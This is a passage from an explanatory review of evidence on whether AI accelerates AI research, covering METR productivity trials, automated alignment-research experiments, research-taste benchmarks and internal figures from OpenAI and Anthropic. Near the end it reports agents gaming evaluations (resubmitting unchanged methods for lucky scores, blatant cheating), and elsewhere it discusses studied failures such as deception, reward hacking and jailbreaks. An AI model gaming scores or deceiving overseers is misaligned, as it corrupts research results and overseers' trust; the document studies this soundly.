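One reply to the skeptics is that the developers were new to the tools. Kwa attributes their misjudgment partly to inexperience with AI and notes that this does not apply to Anthropic's staff. METR's data only weakly support inexperience as an explanation. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

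A better reply is that the result may not hold in other settings or with later models. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even these developers. They had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on several of the same projects, could often get the core of a task right but usually failed on the rest of what reviewers wanted, such as tests and documentation. A better model might close that gap, and by late 2025 developers were using agents that could work through a whole task with little help.

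### The follow-up and its selection problem

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust the results.

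| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR (2026) calls the second figure a "speedup of -18%," which is easy to misread. The negative number means that the returning developers took less time with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless describes their estimate as essentially unchanged from the first trial. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that overstate the result by presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. Both intervals include zero, and the change from +19% to −18% may partly reflect which 10 of the 16 developers came back.

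The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that risk. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI explain most of the reluctance, but it can't separate the two causes.

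Developers can distort the estimate by withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most. One participant told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine ordinary ones, which take 2 hours each by hand and 5% less with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 hours with AI, a saving of 50%. A regression like METR's would give about 24%, because it averages proportional changes and so gives the long task less weight. If the developer withholds the long task, both methods give 5%. Randomization doesn't correct this, because the developer decides which tasks to submit before the coin flip.

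Losing enthusiastic developers pushes the estimate in the same direction, and losing tasks after random assignment can too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR says the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the published data to make a rough guess at the size of the bias. The saving was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those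 with the largest gains. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, which TFD presents as an illustration based on generous assumptions, not a best guess. The figure could still be too low if the missing tasks were like the 20-hour one, because this kind of adjustment can't account for gains larger than those in the data.

Time had also become hard to measure, since some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and a developer with agents does three such tasks side by side in three hours. Logging three hours for each task makes AI appear to make them take 50% longer, while dividing the time among them gives one hour each, twice as fast as by hand. The second figure is the one that matters for output, but developers who switch between agents all day may not know how to divide their time.

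METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. Kwa goes further, treating developers' unwillingness to work without AI as a sign that it helps them a great deal. The first trial is a reason for caution, because some of its developers found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down. One participant in the follow-up compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe a large time saving or just a more comfortable way to work. Still, the estimate for returning developers moved in AI's favor despite a bias against it. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the follow-up doesn't establish any particular speedup.

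### Trials in which everyone has AI

To get around the problem, METR considered paying more for short, intensive experiments or giving every developer the same task. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from withholding tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who are enthusiastic about AI. METR also looked for evidence that needs no control group. In one of its *Notes*, Amy Deng tried to estimate an upper bound on AI's productivity gains using 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with the coding agent Claude Code.

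METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design in machine learning. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

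Participants in the pilot did not have to give up AI and could not withhold tasks. Counting only active human work also avoids some of the confusion about time that passes while agents run. But without an AI-free group, the pilot could not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also used a single task with a clear numerical score, the kind of work at which AI tends to do best.

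Comparing two models may be more useful for this dispute than comparing a model with no AI, because the feedback loop depends on how much each better model adds. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% gain in productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model four points better would have to make AI research about 1.75 times as productive (1.15^4). A 1.8-fold gain would be enough for an improvement of about four points, but only if it held across all of AI research, which one optimization task can't show.

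Repeating such trials with each new model would show whether the gains are growing. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, suggests having engineers do about 50 tasks with the latest model, averaging an hour each, and comparing their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for specialists such as AI researchers. No one would have to work without AI, but the measured speedup would be only as accurate as the estimates of unaided time.

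An unplanned experiment suggested less benefit from better models. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for two and a half weeks its users mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared how much work they merged before, during and after the cutoff. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the downgrade barely changed the amount merged. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, although first adopting a coding agent did bring one.

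These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, so Fable 5's advantage over it may be smaller. The amount of merged work also depends on how quickly colleagues review changes, and a better model might improve the quality of changes without increasing their number. But Hua's result is evidence against expecting a 1.8-fold gain on one task to become a 1.8-fold gain in a team's output.

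### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

Researchers disagree about what counts as productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in the literature on AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. The overview in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that controlled experiments give mostly positive results, but that a few show no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's work.

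The choice of measure matters because a gain in one step of the work may disappear in the next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 as they adopted AI at different times. Because adoption was not randomized, the study assumes that early adopters would otherwise have developed like companies that adopted late or not at all. After companies adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished software tasks rose by a small amount that Chen and Stratton could not distinguish from zero, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

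Code review offset much of the gain. Reviewers took longer, left more comments, and sent back a larger share of the changes. *Vibe Coding* describes a similar pattern in data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, where review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

Extra code can also be padding. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take, even though each task was fixed in advance. Kwa analyzed the ten developers with usable data in both conditions and estimated that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task with AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or documentation, but line counts are not a substitute for measuring research output.

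In AI research, waiting for experiments can shrink the gain further. Suppose a project takes ten days: one to plan, two to write code, six to wait for a training run and one to interpret the results. Suppose also that a flawless trial finds that AI makes the coding four times faster. The project would then take 8.5 days, a speedup of only about 1.18 times. The researcher could use the waiting time for a second project, but that project would also need computing power.

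Now suppose AI doesn't change how fast the researcher writes code but helps find a change that halves the training time, as METR's pilot asked people to do for a fine-tuning script. The project takes seven days, and every later project that uses the faster method also benefits. A trial that timed only the coding would show no gain from this more valuable kind of help.

A trial of coding tasks therefore measures task speedup, the first of the four quantities between faster work and faster AI progress. To measure more than that, a company would have to randomize whole research teams for months, keep their computing budgets equal, and compare the improvements they found. METR's pilot suggests giving some teams an older model, so that no one has to work without AI. The company would have to accept slower research from those teams during the trial, and it might need many teams to get a clear answer,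 since a few lucky discoveries could easily outweigh the effect of the model.

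## How AI systems perform when given research to do

Trials like METR's time people who work with AI. To test whether AI could do the research alone, experimenters give it a problem and score the result. They have mostly chosen problems with a clear numerical score, and AI now often does better on these than human researchers. There is less evidence on whether AI can judge what is worth researching, and that evidence is mixed.

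### Repairing alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix. These are behaviors developers don't want in a model, such as deceiving users or obeying a disguised harmful request (a "jailbreak"). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

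Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

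The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and a method raises that to 70%, the method closes half the gap. They measured each failure on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general ability.

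The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the best AI method closed 67%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead.

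Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers only 20%. The 20% appears to be an average over the human ideas, since the best of them closed at least half the gap. The comparison was also uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. Still, being able to try 150 ideas is a real advantage of AI, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

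Agents had already done well on another open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at this. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, which took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

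These experiments changed how models behave, but a software intelligence explosion needs AI that makes its successors more capable. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable successor, to fix all ten failures at once. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 tuned its data to the same kind of audit that produced these scores.

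### Judging what to research

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and the measure of success. To automate its research fully, a company would also need AI that can decide which problems and experiments deserve attention, a skill researchers call "research taste."

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that person's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among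 the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some of the models' weakness may also be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

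The human researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Another objected that the models had no chance to discuss their choices. One of the test's creators conceded that it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Because nobody carried out the proposals, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

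An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), asked models which papers would gain citations fastest and compared their answers with what had actually happened. The models did badly, though Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a poor measure of good taste.

Models did much better when they could run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed its own experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and their best attempt set the standard.

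Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the compute it saves. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

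The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Both trends can be true if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because even a small improvement then takes many hours of computing. Proponents can therefore cite the acceleration, while skeptics can cite the final scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the probability that improving taste alone could sustain an explosion from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution. It assumes that the trend will continue and that eight small problems with quick feedback represent the work of leading AI companies.

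TASTE and TasteVal gave such different results partly because they test different skills. In the LessWrong discussion, a creator of TASTE distinguished taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. Companies can train models on the first kind, so the creator expects it to improve quickly, but does not know how much of that improvement will carry over to the second.

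### Published discoveries

If AI is already speeding up research, the public record of discoveries might show it. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected every public series they could find for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, including those made without AI, so the series should reflect both AI working alone and people working with it. AI agents gathered the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that it probably still contains mistakes.

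Discoveries of security flaws accelerated sharply in 2026. The developers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. But by the security firm VulnCheck's count, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of known flaws rose 45%. The extra flaws may be less important on average, or attackers may not have caught up yet.

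Cunningham and Rush thought that an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though nobody knows how much the extra papers contribute. By then, AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The evidence is much stronger now because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set chosen in 2000 that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

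The seven series on optimization are the most relevant to this dispute, and none showed a clear acceleration. Two track public contests in training small AI models. In the nanoGPT contest, people try to train a language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The time needed has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small share of that drop. The CIFAR-10 contest is a similar race in image recognition. The other five series track a chess program, data compression, two measures of progress on scheduling-type problems, and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply large matrices.

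METR also lists improvements that AI systems have made to AI software:

| Improvement | Gain | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a low-level routine, in the Gemini model (2025) | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter | A full-scale model |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check (2026) | Text generation over 15% more efficient | OpenAI's own systems |
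| An AI system from the company Hiverge set a CIFAR-10 record | About 23% less time than the old record of 2.59 seconds | A small image model |
| AI made five contributions to the nanoGPT contest | A small share of the 700-fold total | A small language model |

The first two gains held at the scale that matters to companies, but they were modest. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved little overall because the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. If training methods improve as quickly as they have in the nanoGPT contest, roughly 2.5-fold a year, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress. The contest records may not carry over to large models at all. None of the four gains is a new architecture like the transformer.

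Cunningham and Rush find the lack of acceleration puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple AI model to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that contests like nanoGPT attract far less money than finding and fixing security flaws, for which Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. Some fields may also be harder for AI than others, or the data may be too poor to show a change.

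Another explanation is secrecy. Companies have good reason to hide improvements to their training methods, and Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 can help with developing frontier models. The public record is therefore weak evidence about progress inside the companies. But it counts against the idea that AI speeds up all research with an easily measured score, because AI has not visibly sped up progress in these contests.

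### The analogy with mathematics

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) argues that AI research closely resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at. In April 2025, Patel had asked why models that had memorized so much had not made a single discovery. Earlier in 2026, he still thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

The speed of progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind, along with debates on the subject and evidence from AI companies. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the fall of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

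Ord pointed out that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works. He therefore thinks working through thousands of small questions would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

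Patel thinks much of the remaining progress will come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many people had already recognized the value of attention, its core mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The example is less convincing than it looks, because we now know which combination of ideas worked, while researchers then had many they could have tried. Small experiments might also have understated the transformer's benefits, which grow with scale.

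Critics of the analogy can reply that the scarce skill is choosing the problem, which people had already done in mathematics. METR quotes Anthropic's account that a non-mathematician on its staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. But mathematicians had known since 1859 that the problem was important. METR warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

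AI companies also start with a clear goal, to build a better model with the same compute. The hard part is choosing among the many ways to pursue it. Chen and colleagues tested part of this skill by starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human direction added little on these narrow problems.

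The agents' own choices were conventional, however. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better than the usual one in an open-ended audit for power seeking, but worse in one for sycophancy. Models also struggle with more varied work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

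A second objection to the analogy is that ideas in AI research take more computation to check. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a training method means training a model. Chen and colleagues' agents could make about 150 attempts per failure because each took half an hour on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips could test 48,000 ideas a day. If every idea needed all 1,000 chips for two days, the same chips could test only about 180 ideas a year.

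Good judgment matters much more for an agent that can test 180 ideas a year than for one that can test 48,000 a day, which can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. TasteVal suggests that AI is getting better at choosing ideas, but a 2.3-fold saving would not make up for tests that require thousands of times the resources. Patel's analogy therefore works best for improvements that show up in small experiments with modest resource needs. Methods that carry over to models 4.7 times as large are encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than that.

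Tests that are easy to run can also mislead. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents submitted, 39 involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which models sometimes cheated blatantly and the scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve. The same problem affects ordinary programming. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

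The danger is greatest in safety research, much of which has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI doing the work is not trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be slower and more expensive for alignment than for capabilities, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Automated research could then improve capabilities faster than safety. For capabilities, a company can at least find out whether a promising training method works by using it in a full-scale training run, although that is the most expensive test.

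## What AI companies' internal records show

AI companies can watch agents work on real research projects, with far more computing power than most outside experimenters can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic published some records of this work in 2026. Most of the figures measure how much researchers use AI and how often it finishes the tasks they give it, but few measure whether the research is getting further as a result.

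### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in two parts, on September 6 and November 18. In the first part, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

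Both parts count how long the agents run, with eight hours of running time as one "agent-workday." Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the later figures, which put the two reports in one series:

| | March 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
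|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | No figure | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | No figure | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without help | 23% | No figure | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks finished without help | 13% | No figure | 35% |

The first two rows measure activity. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach counts as much as one that solves a problem, so *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against taking 3.1 to mean that research is three times faster. The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. They would rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model for the same work.

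The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The increase coincided with growing use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period. A researcher who gets twice as much compute can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from AI. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to publish how many experiments it runs per unit of compute, and preferably how many lead to something useful.

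Agents also save time for the people who used to help researchers fix technical problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels. Needing less help from colleagues removes a delay, though nobody has published an estimate of the time saved.

### What the success rates measure

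For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to review records of researchers' sessions, judge whether the agent in each session had succeeded, and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the reviewing agent could not determine. For example, if 35 of 100 tasks succeeded, 35 failed and 30 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

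From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November percentages are stricter because they count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

The mix of tasks also changed, so the doubling from 23% to 46% does not mean that agents became twice as good at the same work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved code for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, raising monitoring's share of the tasks from 20% to 50% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the model.

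Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, because monitoring was one of the categories that grew most between January and August. But a changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. As people learn that agents can handle routine four-hour tasks, they may delegate harder ones that take just as long. OpenAI could settle the question by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

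Agents still do very little of the planning. OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analyzing and communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. That measure understates the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes only a sentence. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

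People's edge over AI in research ideas may be starting to shrink. For the November report, OpenAI interviewed researchers, who complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop." They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

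### How much research Claude leads

On September 17, Anthropic proposed a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

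IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at its figure of 26% for the share of internal AI research and development work that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), with "leading" at AL4. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration or higher.

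The index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time, as The Rundown AI notes, but it does not measure how much time Claude saves. If the 26% needed no human time and AI helped with nothing else, each researcher could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). But people have to supervise that work, and Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain could be smaller or much larger.

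The underlying change may also have been smaller than a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. A task counts toward the index only when Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of a typical task grew from 45% to 55%, a large amount of work could start counting at once, though each researcher would save only a little more time. Conversely, Claude could get much better at tasks it already does most of without changing the index.

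Skeptics point out that none of Anthropic's R&D work was rated fully autonomous. In EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, the investor Ben Horowitz says four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet. Proponents can reply that AI could speed up research enormously while people still supervise it.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment on its own research. It took difficult points in real sessions and compared the next step the researcher had chosen with the one Claude proposed. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This result is more encouraging for proponents than that of TASTE, where the best model agreed with an expert only 60% of the time. But the test covers only the next step in projects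 that someone had already judged worth doing. It also uses only difficult points, where researchers may have been more likely than usual to choose badly.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. According to tokenfeed, the company regards that figure as almost certainly an overstatement of their productivity gain. In July, Kwa tried to work out what the extra code implies for researcher uplift.

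Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, the special case of the CES formula in which ρ is zero. A researcher's output is (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β), where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If AI helps only with code and increases it by a factor M, the other work cancels out and uplift is M^β. Kwa takes β to be 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

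That formula makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can replace other work, but changing the assumption has surprisingly little effect on the uplift here. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code and would shift their time to other work. They would have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster. They would then spend just 17% of their time coding, and uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, AI would need to make it only 4.8 times faster, and uplift would be 2.91.

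The close agreement is partly a mathematical coincidence, because the effect of elasticity nearly cancels out when M is close to e², or 7.4. It also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If they write more code because they enjoy working with agents, the amount of extra code is a poor measure of its value.

The answer is more sensitive to β and to the quality of the code. The table below applies the Cobb-Douglas rule to different values of each. The second row assumes that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is the middle of a very uncertain range from METR's 2025 trial. The third is closer to the view of Nate Rush at METR, who suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value.

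| Increase in useful code | 30% of time on coding | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an uplift above 2 therefore needs at least a fourfold increase in useful code. If they spent only 30% of their time coding, even an eightfold increase would not be enough.

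AI may also speed up unimportant code much more than important code. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work. In one version, AI makes low-stakes code about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Across the cases Kwa finds plausible, uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for wordier code.

Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Redwood Research made a similar argument in October 2025, guessing that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

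Kwa thinks wordier AI code can explain only part of the increase. Code per contributor had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Newer models do not seem much wordier, so the later growth probably reflects more work. AI could also help with tasks other than code. If it made people 1.3 times as productive at those tasks, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

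Kwa thinks uplift is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. He is also less sure who the average includes. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if everyone else worked as before.

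Anthropic itself seems to report a smaller speedup. In April, it wrote that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa argues that there is probably no contradiction, because experiments also need compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development only 1.77 times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

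### Surveys of staff

Companies can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. In November 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3, according to figures quoted in wunan's shortform. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high estimates. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat lower.

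Between those two polls, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It used the answers to argue that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about that risk.

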